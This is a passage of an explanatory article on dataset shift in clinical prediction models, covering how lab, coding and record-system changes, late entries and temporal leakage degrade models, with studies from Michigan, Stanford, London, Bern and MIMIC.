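# Dataset shift and preprocessing failures in clinical models that depend on changing health-record data

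## Health-record data, clinical prediction models and dataset shift

A clinical prediction model is a program or formula that uses recorded facts about a patient to estimate the probability of an event, such as death in hospital or sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection. Older models are short scores that a doctor can add up on paper. Most newer ones take their inputs automatically from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's or clinic's working database of diagnoses, orders, results, measurements and notes. The spread of these databases has made models much easier to build. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) cites a count of over 250,000 papers on risk models and an estimate that building one model into a hospital's daily work costs $200,000.

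Developers fit a model to the records of past patients. Each patient contributes a set of features, the model's input variables, and a label, the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. The model usually stays fixed after that, but hospital staff change how they keep records whenever treatment, quality reporting or billing requires it. These changes produce dataset shift, a difference between the distribution of the data that developers used to build the model and the distribution of the data it now receives.

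### From a blood test to a risk score

A hospital might run a model that predicts acute kidney injury using creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

The choice of tests shapes the data in health records, and it depends on the patient's condition and on hospital procedure, as Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*. They also list five times that can attach to a single blood test result: when the doctor ordered the test, when the nurse was due to collect the sample, when the nurse collected it, when a preliminary value appeared and when the laboratory validated the value. The collection time matters clinically because the blood reflects the patient's condition at that moment, but a live model can use the value only from the time it appears.

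Doctors and their departments decide which tests to order. A department might add creatinine to an order set, a template that requests several tests at once, and it has no particular reason to tell the prediction model's owner. Patients with no suspected kidney trouble then start to have creatinine results. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues warn in the *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* that routine orders of this kind can inflate risk scores, because many models use whether a test was ordered, as well as its result.

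The sample goes to an analyser, which sends its reading to the laboratory information system, the laboratory's own database. Laboratory staff control both, and can replace an instrument or change a reporting unit. Little of this detail reaches the electronic health record (EHR). In *Analysis of laboratory data transmission between two healthcare institutions*, Luu, Campbell and colleagues (2024) followed nine tests for a simulated patient at hospitals in Omaha and Dallas. They used the average values that laboratories with the same instruments had reported for a shared reference specimen. High-sensitivity troponin I, a marker of heart damage, was 14 pg/mL on the Omaha instrument and 44.1 pg/mL on the Dallas one. Neither hospital's EHR displayed the instrument or the method.

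The laboratory system sends the result to the EHR as a message in HL7 (Health Level Seven), a standard for electronic messages between health-care information systems. In the hospitals that *Automatic Electronic Laboratory-Based Reporting of Notifiable Infectious Diseases* (2002) covers, the laboratory computer generated a message as soon as a technician entered a result. A code in the message identifies the test. Hospitals long made up their own codes, but there is a shared alternative called LOINC (Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes), a catalogue of laboratory tests that the Regenstrief Institute, a US non-profit, has maintained since 1994, according to *Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC®) Applied to Microbiology* (2021). Picking the right LOINC code is difficult because the facts that determine it are rarely recorded in one field, as *Harmonizing Logical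 Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026) points out.

Interface engineers at the hospital or a vendor maintain these messages, and the standards give them considerable discretion. Luu and colleagues found one hospital using different HL7 versions for orders and for results. For three of the six tests they compared, the two hospitals' LOINC codes differed because some codes were retired or specified the wrong specimen type or method. *“Meaningful use” of electronic health records and its relevance to laboratories* (2011) raises the difficulty that US law makes the laboratory responsible for accurate transmission even though it may have no control over the receiving EHR. That responsibility typically ends at the EHR, the first downstream system, well before the data reach a prediction model.

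The vendor controls the EHR software, and the hospital's IT staff control its configuration, including the catalogue of items that users can record. Albu and colleagues give the example of a catheter that appears as "CVC" in one period and "central venous catheter" in another. Unless someone maps both names to the same concept, the extracted data have a gap. Coders enter most diagnoses after discharge, for billing, using International Classification of Diseases (ICD) codes. A new edition replaces the whole code list, as when US hospitals moved from ICD-9 to ICD-10.

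A scheduled job, often nightly, then copies the EHR into a data warehouse for research and reporting. The warehouse identifies each test by a local item number that has no meaning outside that database. Creatinine, for example, is item 50912 in MIMIC, a widely used research database of intensive-care records, and its LOINC code is 2160-0. *lab* (2023), an R package, uses a lookup table to translate item numbers into LOINC codes, and writes "NA" where the table has no entry. If the laboratory begins to report creatinine under a new item number and nobody extends the table, the new results still reach the warehouse, but a program that selects creatinine by its LOINC code will miss them.

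In the last step, preprocessing, a data scientist's program maps codes, converts units, summarises repeated measurements and fills gaps. The model then turns the finished row of features into a score. Filling a gap using a rule or an estimate is called imputation. If the rule is to insert a typical value, a patient with failing kidneys whose creatinine result is lost will be scored as if their kidney function were typical.

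In live use, a new result or a timer prompts the EHR to send the patient's data to a prediction service. The data is generally sent in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard for exchanging health records between programs. The service prepares the data, runs the model and returns a score, which the EHR shows as an alert or a flag. The extraction and preparation have to match those used for the training data; a mismatch is called infrastructure shift.

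The model's owner usually controls only this last stretch. It is hard to know how often the rest breaks, but malfunctions in simpler alert rules, which depend on the same feeds, give some idea. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* is a US patient-safety agency's summary of case studies and a survey of chief medical informatics officers. It reports that nearly all health systems had seen such rules malfunction, most of them within the previous 12 months. In the case studies, the causes included software updates and differences in data fields and codes, and the faults often went undetected. The survey counts all malfunctions, including rules switched off by accident, so it doesn't give a rate for data faults alone.

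### What shifts

The standard definition comes from machine learning. Write X for the features and Y for the outcome. Dataset shift is a change in their joint distribution P(X,Y) between training and use, the definition that Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008) give in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*. The joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y),

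and the usual kinds of shift correspond to a change in one factor while its partner holds still.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, after a city hospital takes over rural practices, its patients may be older, but a patient with given features has the same risk as before. A model that has learned the true P(Y|X) still estimates risk correctly. Real models only approximate it, and they fit best where the training data were dense. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, note that a model's performance is not guaranteed on kinds of patients missing from its training data.

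Prior probability shift is a change in outcome prevalence, P(Y), while the distribution of patient features given the outcome, P(X|Y), stays the same. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds of the outcome change by the same factor, the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. If prevalence falls from 10% to 5%, the factor is (5/95)/(10/90), or about 0.47, and a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of about 32%. The ranking of patients doesn't change, but the probabilities need recalibration, which is simple if the new prevalence is known.

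Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). Patients with the same features now have a different risk, perhaps because an effective new treatment has been introduced. Correcting a model for this requires new outcome data or assumptions about what changed, because the inputs alone don't determine the new relationship.

Many failures of health-record feeds fit none of these descriptions well, because the patients have not changed. Let Z be the patient's unobserved true state and let the recorded input be X = g(Z), where g stands for everything between the bedside and the feature: ordering, analyser, units, codes, mapping and imputation. In these failures, the distribution of Z and the risk associated with each state stay the same, but g changes. Amos Storkey calls this case domain shift in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, and his examples include inflation and changed units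 of measurement. Castro and colleagues call the imaging version acquisition shift, treat it as a change in P(X|Z), and suggest that similar reasoning could extend to patient records.

Luu and colleagues give values for D-dimer, a marker of blood clots, of 278.721 ng/mL in Omaha and 0.368 mcg/mL in Dallas, both under the same LOINC code. If a model built on Omaha data received the Dallas number unconverted, its input would be a thousand times too small. Multiplying by 1,000 gives 368 ng/mL and corrects the unit error. The remaining gap between 279 and 368 comes from the instruments, and closing it would require a study comparing them.

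A change in g alters P(X) and usually P(Y|X) as well, so from the data alone it can look like covariate shift or concept shift. Suppose average creatinine rises by a tenth. If sicker patients are arriving, the model's higher scores are right and the model needs no change. If the laboratory has recalibrated its analyser, the scores are wrong and the input needs correcting. Because Z is not observed, telling the two apart generally requires knowing what happened upstream.

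The distinction also affects how a model can be repaired. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (Eastwood, Mason and colleagues, 2021) defines measurement shift as change after which restoring the old features is enough to restore performance, without learning new ones. The paper studies images, but the idea also applies to health records. If only the units changed, converting them back restores the old model's performance. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) likewise notes that correcting a technical error, such as one introduced by a revised data standard, can sometimes restore a clinical model. These repairs work only if the new record still holds the information. Conversion cannot recover a result that the laboratory has stopped sending, or separate two diagnoses that a new code has merged.

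Shifts also differ in timing. A software release changes g overnight, and a plot of the feature by date will often show the step. Statins, which lower cholesterol, changed the risk of heart disease gradually, and the predictions of models of that risk diverged from actual outcomes as more people took the drugs. Influenza returns every winter, so a model can be wrong in January and right again in June without being changed. Comparing each month only with the previous one may well reveal a sudden shift like the software release, but will probably miss a gradual one like the spread of statins.

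### Four measures of accuracy

Whether a shift appears to matter depends on the measure. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed outcome rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), and lower is better. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the outcome.

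In an invented example, a model predicts risks of 20%, 40% and 60% for three groups of 100 patients. The outcome occurs in 20, 40 and 60 patients respectively, so the model is perfectly calibrated. The hospital flags anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. A fault then lowers every prediction by 15 percentage points.

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the three groups | 20%, 40%, 60% | 5%, 25%, 45% |
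| AUROC | 0.685 | 0.685 |
| Average predicted risk (true rate 40%) | 40% | 25% |
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.236 |
| PPV | 50% | 60% |
| Flagged, of the 120 patients with the outcome | 100 | 60 |

Subtracting 0.15 from every patient's score leaves AUROC unchanged, because AUROC depends only on which of two patients has the higher score. Calibration becomes much worse, with patients in the lowest group having four times their predicted risk. The Brier score rises by only 0.0225 (0.15 squared), which would be easy to overlook on a chart. PPV improves because the patients still above the threshold are the sickest, but 40 patients who needed a flag no longer get one.

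In a logistic regression, still the most common kind of clinical model, an analyser that reads low by a constant amount lowers every patient's log-odds equally, which preserves the ranking of patients. Real faults are seldom so uniform. A fault that affects one ward but not others reorders patients, and AUROC will usually fall.

Guo and colleagues reviewed 15 studies that had tried to protect clinical models against temporal shift (shift over time). All 11 that checked calibration reported that it had worsened, but only 3 of the 12 that checked discrimination, the ability to rank patients, usually measured by AUROC, reported a decline. This contrast is weaker than it looks because those three studies all came from one Boston hospital, there was no agreed threshold for deterioration, and researchers who try to fix a problem have usually already found one. Still, it would be unwise to take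 a steady AUROC as proof that a model's predicted risks are accurate.

Another weakness of PPV is that it changes with prevalence, even when the model separates sick patients from healthy ones equally well. A model that flags 80% of patients with the outcome and 10% of those without it has a PPV of 47% when prevalence is 10% and 30% when prevalence is 5%.

### The 2021 letter to clinicians

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* by Samuel Finlayson, Adarsh Subbaswamy and colleagues, asks whether clinicians are ready to recognise when an AI system has stopped working properly. Its main example is a widely adopted sepsis alert from Epic Systems, an EHR vendor, used at the University of Michigan Hospital. In April 2020 the hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of the letter's authors chairs, switched the alert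 off because it was firing spuriously. The letter attributes the spurious alerts to changes in who was in the hospital during the COVID-19 pandemic and to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. In the terms above, these are covariate shift and concept shift.

The letter defines dataset shift more narrowly than the machine-learning literature does, as a mismatch that makes a system underperform. Its checklist groups the causes into technology, population and setting, and behaviour. This suits a hospital better than grouping them by probability factors, because a committee can ask whether the laboratory has a new assay but cannot inspect P(Y|X). Many of the technology entries are changes in g. For example, high-sensitivity troponin tests detect amounts that older tests missed, so a detectable level no longer means what it did. A routine EHR update may also change the definition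 of a variable that a model uses. The behavioural causes include responses to payment rules, as when hospitals documented more sepsis after payment for it began to differ from payment for other causes of death.

For each cause, the letter recommends that the governance committee learn of upstream IT changes in advance and monitor the model's accuracy, and that frontline clinicians report predictions that conflict with their own judgement. The letter's examples show that such failures happen, but it does not estimate how often. The committee's tasks have not become routine since then. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, found that monitoring is widely recommended but that standards for what to measure and when to act are still incomplete.

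Relying on clinicians to notice problems works best for failures like Michigan's, where the model raised too many alarms and the staff who answered them could see something was wrong. The fault in the invented example would be much harder to notice on a ward, because fewer alerts would fire, a larger share would be correct, and the 40 patients without a flag would look like low-risk patients in the EHR.

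## Why a model sees different data live than in its training extract

A model can receive different data in live use than it did in training, even if the hospital changes nothing. Developers usually train it on a retrospective extract, a copy of the records taken weeks or years after the patients went home. By then staff have entered late results, corrected mistakes and coded the diagnoses. In live use, the model reads each record while staff are still filling it in.

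### Late, backdated and revised entries

Many entries reach the database well after the event they describe. Nurses often chart at the end of a round or a shift, and they enter the time they gave the care, not the time they typed the entry. The examples below come from Albu and colleagues.

| Entry | Time shown in the extract | When a live model could first use it |
|---|---|---|
| Wound-care observation | 08:20, the nurse's estimate of the visit | 10:13 |
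| Nursing task done at 09:12 and saved under its planned time | 08:00 | 11:31 |
| Positive microbiology result | When the nurse drew the blood | Often more than a day later |
| Diagnosis code | None; the code belongs to the whole admission | Usually after discharge |

If a developer reconstructs what a model would have known at 9 a.m. by selecting every entry with an earlier timestamp, the selection will include a wound-care observation that was timestamped before 9 but typed later. A large share of timestamps exactly on the hour suggests that the software filled in scheduled times.

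Staff also overwrite entries. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the start and end dates of drug orders change with the treatment plan, and the flag that marks a laboratory result as abnormal can appear up to a day after the result, as Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) report in *Mind the Performance Gap*. Patient class, the administrative category that separates inpatients from other patients, can change during a stay. Most EHR systems do not keep a full history of such changes, and extracts rarely include the history that exists. A model is therefore trained on the last version of an entry but may have to use an earlier one when it runs live.

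Training and live data can also come from different databases. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes Stanford's system for running researchers' models inside its EHR. The researchers train their models on data from a research warehouse, which has been transformed several times from the original records, but the live inputs come directly from the database that staff write to. Someone has to map every element in one database to its counterpart in the other. Stanford's models represent drugs, diagnoses and past results as counts, so a drug whose code fails to match would look the same as a drug the patient never took.

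Sometimes the live data do not arrive. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a warning model for 90 days in a children's intensive-care unit in Philadelphia. Their program requested new data from the EHR every 30 minutes. Requests failed intermittently, and when one did, the program reused the most recent stored values, if there were any. This allows the model to keep producing scores, but users can't tell that a score is based on old values unless the system also shows the age of those values.

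### Information from the future

These differences can make a model look better in development than it will be in use. In temporal leakage, the training extract contains facts recorded after the time of prediction. The model learns to rely on them, and a test on data from the same extract overstates its performance because those data contain such facts too.

Diagnosis codes are the clearest case. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital using only the ICD codes from the same admission. With data from 422,534 MIMIC admissions, the models reached AUROCs of 0.971 to 0.976, higher than published models that also used the rest of the record. The strongest predictors included cardiac arrest, brain death and an encounter for palliative care. One model also gave weight to superficial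 injury of the cornea, possibly because staff document minor complaints when a patient is otherwise stable.

A live model would have none of these codes in time. The experiment gives something like an upper limit on the problem, since most real models mix codes with other inputs, and doctors know of some diagnoses, such as diabetes, from earlier visits. But using such codes is common. Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 prediction studies that used MIMIC, starting with the most cited per year. Of the 92 that predicted an event in the same admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, despite explicit warnings in the database's documentation. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun those models without the codes, so it is unclear how much of the models' accuracy came from leakage.

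Keeping only the codes with a "present on admission" flag does not limit a training extract to data the live model would have had, because coders assign the flag after they have assigned the codes. Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting data by storage time, when the EHR saved the entry. This removes late entries but cannot recover overwritten ones. If a laboratory issued a preliminary result at noon and revised it at six, and the database kept only the revision, selecting by storage time will show no result at three o'clock, although the live model would have had the preliminary one.

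The choice of patients can also introduce leakage. A team building a model for cardiac patients might select them from the extract by their discharge codes or by a stay on the cardiology ward, but the full list of these patients isn't available on the day of admission. Albu and colleagues point out that some of them come in through the emergency department and spend days in intensive care before they reach cardiology. A live system would therefore either miss them early on or have to score many people whom the developers never considered.

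### The Michigan study

Ötles and colleagues named infrastructure shift and measured it separately from temporal shift. Their model was a logistic regression that predicted infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea and spreads in hospitals. They trained it on 175,934 admissions from 2013 to 2017. It scored patients on each day of their stay using 8,070 yes-or-no features, such as whether the patient had received a certain drug or stayed on a certain ward.

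The training data came from the hospital's research warehouse. A nightly job copied most of the EHR into a reporting database, and another job passed the data on to the warehouse, where they arrived between a day and a week after entry. That was too slow for scoring current patients, so the team built a second pipeline with custom web services that fetched drugs, vital signs and ward locations with a delay of less than eight hours. Laboratory results and admissions came through existing interfaces, and older history still came from the warehouse. The live system used the hospital census to identify inpatients because patient class was not yet final. After extraction, both pipelines applied the same preprocessing.

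The model ran on the live pipeline from 10 July 2020 to 30 June 2021, and no clinician saw its scores. It covered 26,864 admissions, and the infection occurred in 188 (0.7%) of them. The model's results on warehouse data from the year before came from both a different year and a different pipeline. To separate the effects of the two, the team later extracted the live year's data again through the warehouse, which gave them two versions of the data for the same patients and months.

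Let p be a measure of accuracy for which higher is better. The performance gap then splits into two parts:

gap = p(2019–20, warehouse) − p(2020–21, live)

= [p(2019–20, warehouse) − p(2020–21, warehouse)] + [p(2020–21, warehouse) − p(2020–21, live)]

The added term, accuracy on the re-extracted year, is subtracted once and added once, so it cancels. Only the year changes inside the first pair of brackets, which gives the part due to time, and only the pipeline changes inside the second, which gives the part due to infrastructure. For the Brier score, where lower is better, the signs are reversed so that a positive number always means worse performance.

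| | 2019–20, warehouse | 2020–21, warehouse | 2020–21, live | Time part | Infrastructure part | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.778 | 0.783 | 0.767 | −0.005 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Brier score | 0.163 | 0.186 | 0.189 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.026 |

On warehouse data the model ranked patients slightly better in the pandemic year than in the year before. It lost ground only when its inputs came from the live pipeline, so the infrastructure part accounts for the whole fall in AUROC and a little more. For the Brier score the order is reversed, and time accounts for almost nine-tenths of the loss. (The published Brier gap is 0.025, because the published figures are rounded.)

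The AUROC gap was small, and neither the gap (95% confidence interval −0.033 to 0.056) nor the part attributed to infrastructure shift was statistically significant. The study had too few infected patients, 157 in one year and 188 in the other, to measure a difference of 0.01 precisely. The paper's abstract attributes the gap primarily to infrastructure shift, but this holds only for AUROC, and only as a best estimate for one model at one hospital.

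Because so few patients became infected, a model that gave everyone a risk of 0.7% would have had a Brier score of about 0.007. Scores of 0.163 and above mean that the model's outputs were far higher than the true risks in both years, partly because the team scored each patient's highest daily output. The increase in Brier score between the years therefore mostly reflects higher outputs for patients who never became infected. These higher outputs matter if the hospital uses a fixed alert threshold. At the threshold the team had set on 2018–19 data, PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%.

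Ötles and colleagues compared every feature on every patient-day between the pipelines. Of the 8,070 features, 6,178 (77%) differed at least once, and 1,612 (20%) differed on more than 1% of patient-days. The resulting risk scores still had a correlation of 0.9, because many features carry little weight in the model.

To find which differences between the live and warehouse data affected performance, the team replaced one group of features at a time in the live dataset with the warehouse version and recalculated AUROC. They used data up to 21 December 2020, for which the live AUROC was 0.769. Replacing medication history, meaning drugs from hospital stays in the previous 90 days, raised it to 0.787, a gain of 0.018. Replacing current medications raised it by 0.005, and replacing ward locations raised it by 0.003. Some swaps lowered it slightly, by 0.003 for vital signs and 0.002 for past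 diagnoses. The effects of separate swaps need not add up to the total effect, so the gain from one group can exceed the 0.016 lost to infrastructure differences over the whole year.

Medication history ranked first, which is surprising because a patient's past drugs should not change. One reason is that the warehouse lagged by up to a week, so the live system had to fill in the most recent days from other tables. Another is that the system used patient class, which changes over time, to decide which earlier stays counted as inpatient stays.

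Some of the other causes were easier to fix. Both pipelines received identical ward locations from the EHR but transformed them differently, so using the same code for both could fix the mismatch. Entries that staff keep changing are a harder problem. For drugs, the team replaced orders, which doctors often cancel or alter, with administration records, which arrive later but seldom change.

The live pipeline also failed to run on 10 of the 356 days, so patients got no score on those days. Between mid-December and February, a fault in the feed of admissions, discharges and transfers delayed some of the data. This hardly affected the annual figures, but an outage like this can make the model useless for patients in hospital at the time even when AUROC is almost unchanged. In 46 admissions, the highest live score and the highest warehouse score differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to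 1, and 41 of these patients had been in hospital on many of the failed days.

### Later comparisons of live and retrospective results

Several later studies found larger gaps than Michigan's. None of them reports re-extracting the data from the live period, so it is harder to say how much of each gap came from the data pipeline.

At Stanford, Corbin and colleagues ran 12 models live for five weeks in early 2023. When a doctor ordered a blood test, each model predicted whether the result would be abnormal. All 12 had a lower AUROC live than on retrospective data, by between 0.01 (calcium) and 0.08 (sodium). The retrospective data ended in 2021, so changes in patients or practice could explain some of the drop. Corbin and colleagues also suggest two other causes: imperfect mappings between the warehouse and the live database, and data that seemed available in the warehouse but were not available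 in time for the live prediction. The models did better for patients with more features available, which supports this suggestion.

The best evidence on late entries comes from a London hospital trust with three sites. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care unit bed demand* (Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built for the trust. The smaller one used 31 routine features, such as laboratory results and the planned length of the operation. The larger one could also use fields from the booking form and the pre-operative assessment. These additional fields were 85–95% complete in the retrospective extract but 45–55% complete in live data, because staff had often not filled them in yet. Laboratory results and details of the operation were 90–95% complete in both datasets.

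The table gives the typical error, in beds, of each next-day forecast at the largest site. The trust's existing system counts the patients for whom staff have requested an intensive-care bed.

| Forecast | Error, retrospective data | Error, live data |
|---|---|---|
| Existing booking system | 0.96 | 1.64 |
| Larger model | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Smaller model | 1.10 | 1.28 |

The order reversed completely, both here and at a second site. At the third, the booking system was best in both tests. Anyone who had seen only the retrospective results would have kept the booking system or chosen the larger model, and at two sites both choices would have been wrong. But the live test covered only 710 operations over three weeks, with no confidence intervals for these errors. The patients also differed, with 11.4% going to intensive care compared with 16.5% in the retrospective test data. Hunter and colleagues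 still attribute most of the difference in results to incomplete data, noting that both models had been stable over eight months of retrospective data. That conclusion is reasonable given the measured difference in completeness.

The loss was smaller in Philadelphia, where Tweedy and colleagues' model detected 73% of 99 emergencies, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations, compared with 80% at the same threshold in data from 2021 and 2022. The confidence interval, 64% to 81%, includes the earlier figure, and the number of alerts per patient barely changed. A simpler version with 12 variables had been significantly worse than the full 550-variable model in retrospective tests, but in live use it detected 69% of the emergencies, and the difference was no longer significant. With only 99 events, this could be chance, but it fits the London result. A plausible reason for both is that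 each added input is another entry that may be late or missing.

Models that read free text can also lose accuracy in live use. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. Its F1 score, which combines the share of true cases found with the share of detections that are correct, was 0.92 for current side effects in retrospective notes. It was 0.72 over three months of live notes, although that figure also covers labels for the cause of the side effect and the certainty of the diagnosis. The paper attributes the lower score to changes in documentation and patient mix but does not test either explanation.

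### When old results lower the score

A value can be correct and arrive on time but still mislead a model later because nobody has replaced it. This happened with BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in the intensive-care unit of the University Hospital of Bern. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) used MedLog, a protocol that records every prediction with its inputs, to follow BEACON in 212 patients.

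The unit's clinicians noticed that BEACON raised many alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms fell in the first hour, when patients are often unstable and the model has little data. These early alarms were about as frequent in patients who stayed stable as in those who later developed organ failure. The team stopped sending alerts to doctors during that hour.

The other problem, which doctors could not see at the bedside, was that predicted risk was lower when the last lactate measurement was old. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen. Among patients who went into circulatory failure within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last measurement was less than two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A doctor who saw the score fall over the day could easily have taken it as a sign of recovery.

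Noori and colleagues conclude that the model partly uses the time since the last lactate test as a measure of how worried the doctors are. Doctors repeat the test in patients who concern them, so in past records a long gap tends to go with a stable patient. Records contain a lot of this kind of information. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites work on about 42.9 million hospitalisations in which models given only administrative data and the activity of the care team performed nearly as well as published models that used full records. A long gap is misleading when a patient is getting worse and nobody has noticed, which is when a warning system is most useful.

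BEACON's developers had tested for this risk by resampling their test data as if staff had taken measurements at uniform intervals, and they found only a minor effect. But they had labelled every time point with a missing lactate or blood-pressure value as ambiguous and left it out of training and testing. Old results could do the most harm at those time points, which the model had to score in live use.

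The Bern figures are averages over different patients and moments, so they don't prove that the age of the result alone lowered the score. Patients without a recent lactate test may also have had more reassuring heart rates and blood pressures. A direct test would rerun the model on the same inputs, changing only the time since the last measurement.

Alarms may also create a feedback loop by prompting new tests. In the four hours after a circulatory alarm, 74% of patients had a new lactate test, compared with 60% in randomly chosen control periods. If the alarms do prompt tests, patients with an alarm get fresh inputs, while the results of patients without one grow older and their scores fall further. Noori and colleagues caution that doctors may have noticed the deterioration themselves and ordered the test regardless of the alarm.

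## New record systems and new diagnosis codes

The gap between training data and live data can grow much larger when a hospital replaces its record system or adopts a new edition of diagnosis codes, because the program that prepares the inputs may look for names that no longer exist.

### How a retired code lowers a risk score

A preparation program finds a diagnosis by its code and a measurement by its item number. The developer chooses a list of these identifiers, and each one becomes a column in the model's input table. For a diagnosis, the program usually writes 1 if the patient's record contains the code and 0 if it doesn't. Records list only the diseases that patients have, so a missing code normally means that the patient doesn't have the disease. Once a hospital retires a code, new patients all get a 0 in that column, and the model scores them as if they didn't have the disease.

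Consider an invented logistic regression that predicts death within a year. One of its inputs, x, is 1 for patients with ICD-9 code 428.0 (unspecified congestive heart failure), and it has a weight of 0.9:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.9x + other terms

Suppose a patient with heart failure has a predicted risk, p, of 20%, or odds of 0.25. The hospital then moves to ICD-10, and coders record the same condition as I50.9. The model has no weight for that code, and the program still searches for 428.0, finds nothing and sets x to 0. The log-odds fall by 0.9, which multiplies the odds by e^−0.9, or about 0.41. The new odds are about 0.10 and the predicted risk is about 9%, although the patient is as ill as before.

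If the hospital flags patients who score above 15%, this patient is no longer flagged. AUROC also falls, because only the patients with heart failure get lower scores. How far it falls depends on how many patients had the code and how much the model relied on that code.

Retiring a measurement's item number does similar damage, because the measurement then appears to be missing. Imputation may give a patient with a racing heart a typical heart rate, and if the model also uses whether staff took the measurement, the patient's data will wrongly indicate that nobody did. Unlike ordinary missing data, which affects only some patients, a retired item number affects every patient from the day of the change.

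### The 2008 change of record system in Boston

In 2008, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston switched its intensive-care record system from Philips CareVue to MetaVision. Every clinical measurement got a new identifier in new database tables. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045.

The hospital's records make up MIMIC, so many published models use data from both systems. Researchers could not normally see the effect of the change, because MIMIC shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. They split patients into training and test groups at random, so each group contained records from both systems. In *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) got permission to use the real year of care and tested models on later years than the training data.

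The study used data from the first 24 hours of 21,877 first stays in intensive care between 2001 and 2012 to predict death in the unit (7.4% of stays) and a stay of more than three days (47.1%). The inputs were 7 demographic features and hourly averages of 181 laboratory results and vital signs. For each hour, the models also received whether staff had taken each measurement and how long it had been since they last took it.

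The team prepared the 181 measurements in four ways. In the raw version, each item number had its own columns, so no column had data from both systems. The second version used principal component analysis to compress the raw columns into 68 weighted sums. In the third, software read each item's text label and matched it to concepts in the Unified Medical Language System, a large medical thesaurus. For the fourth, people with clinical knowledge sorted the 181 items into 68 groups by hand, converted them to common units and averaged them. They combined items 211 and 220045 as heart rate, and merged finger-stick, serum and whole-blood glucose into one glucose measurement.

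The table gives the results for predicting death. The LSTM and the GRU-D are neural networks that process the hourly data in sequence, and the GRU-D is designed for irregular measurements. For each test year from 2003 on, the team retrained every model on all earlier years. The largest drop is a model's AUROC in 2003 minus its AUROC in its worst later year.

| Model | Average AUROC, raw items | Average AUROC, clinical groups | Largest drop, raw items | Largest drop, clinical groups |
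|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

With raw items, accuracy fell sharply in 2008 even though the models were retrained every year. A model tested on 2009 had trained on seven years of old item numbers and at most one year of new ones. Only the GRU-D began to recover, after about two years of data from the new system. The drops for length of stay were smaller, at 0.10 for the random forest with raw items and 0.03 with clinical groups.

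Neither automatic method did as well as the manual groups. Principal component analysis did worse than the raw items, probably because its weighted sums still included the retired columns. Matching by text label helped the logistic regression and the GRU-D somewhat, but the performance of the random forest and the LSTM did not recover. When Nestor and colleagues instead mixed the years at random, as a conventional test does, principal component analysis raised the logistic regression's AUROC from 0.71 to 0.79.

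Mixing the years also hid most of the raw version's loss in performance. Its random forest scored 0.82 in the mixed test but averaged 0.76 on future years, compared with 0.86 and 0.85 for the version with clinical groups.

With roughly 135 deaths a year, a yearly AUROC has a standard error of about 0.02, so chance could explain the smaller drops in the table but not the gap between 0.29 and 0.06. The LSTM still lost 0.13 with clinical groups. The people who made the groups also had hindsight, because they could see both systems' items. A hospital with a live model in 2008 would have needed someone to add item 220045 to the heart-rate group by the day of the switch. Mapping items to a standard vocabulary involves the same work. The groups are also specific to MIMIC, and Nestor and colleagues note that other record systems would need their own.

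### A sepsis replication and the switch to ICD-10

The same hospital changed from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015, along with the rest of the United States. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) examines how this and other changes over the decade affected sepsis models. Researchers at MIT and a reporter from STAT, a health news site, built imitations of two commercial models, one from Epic Systems and one from Dascena. They worked from the vendors' published lists of inputs because the vendors do not publish the models themselves.

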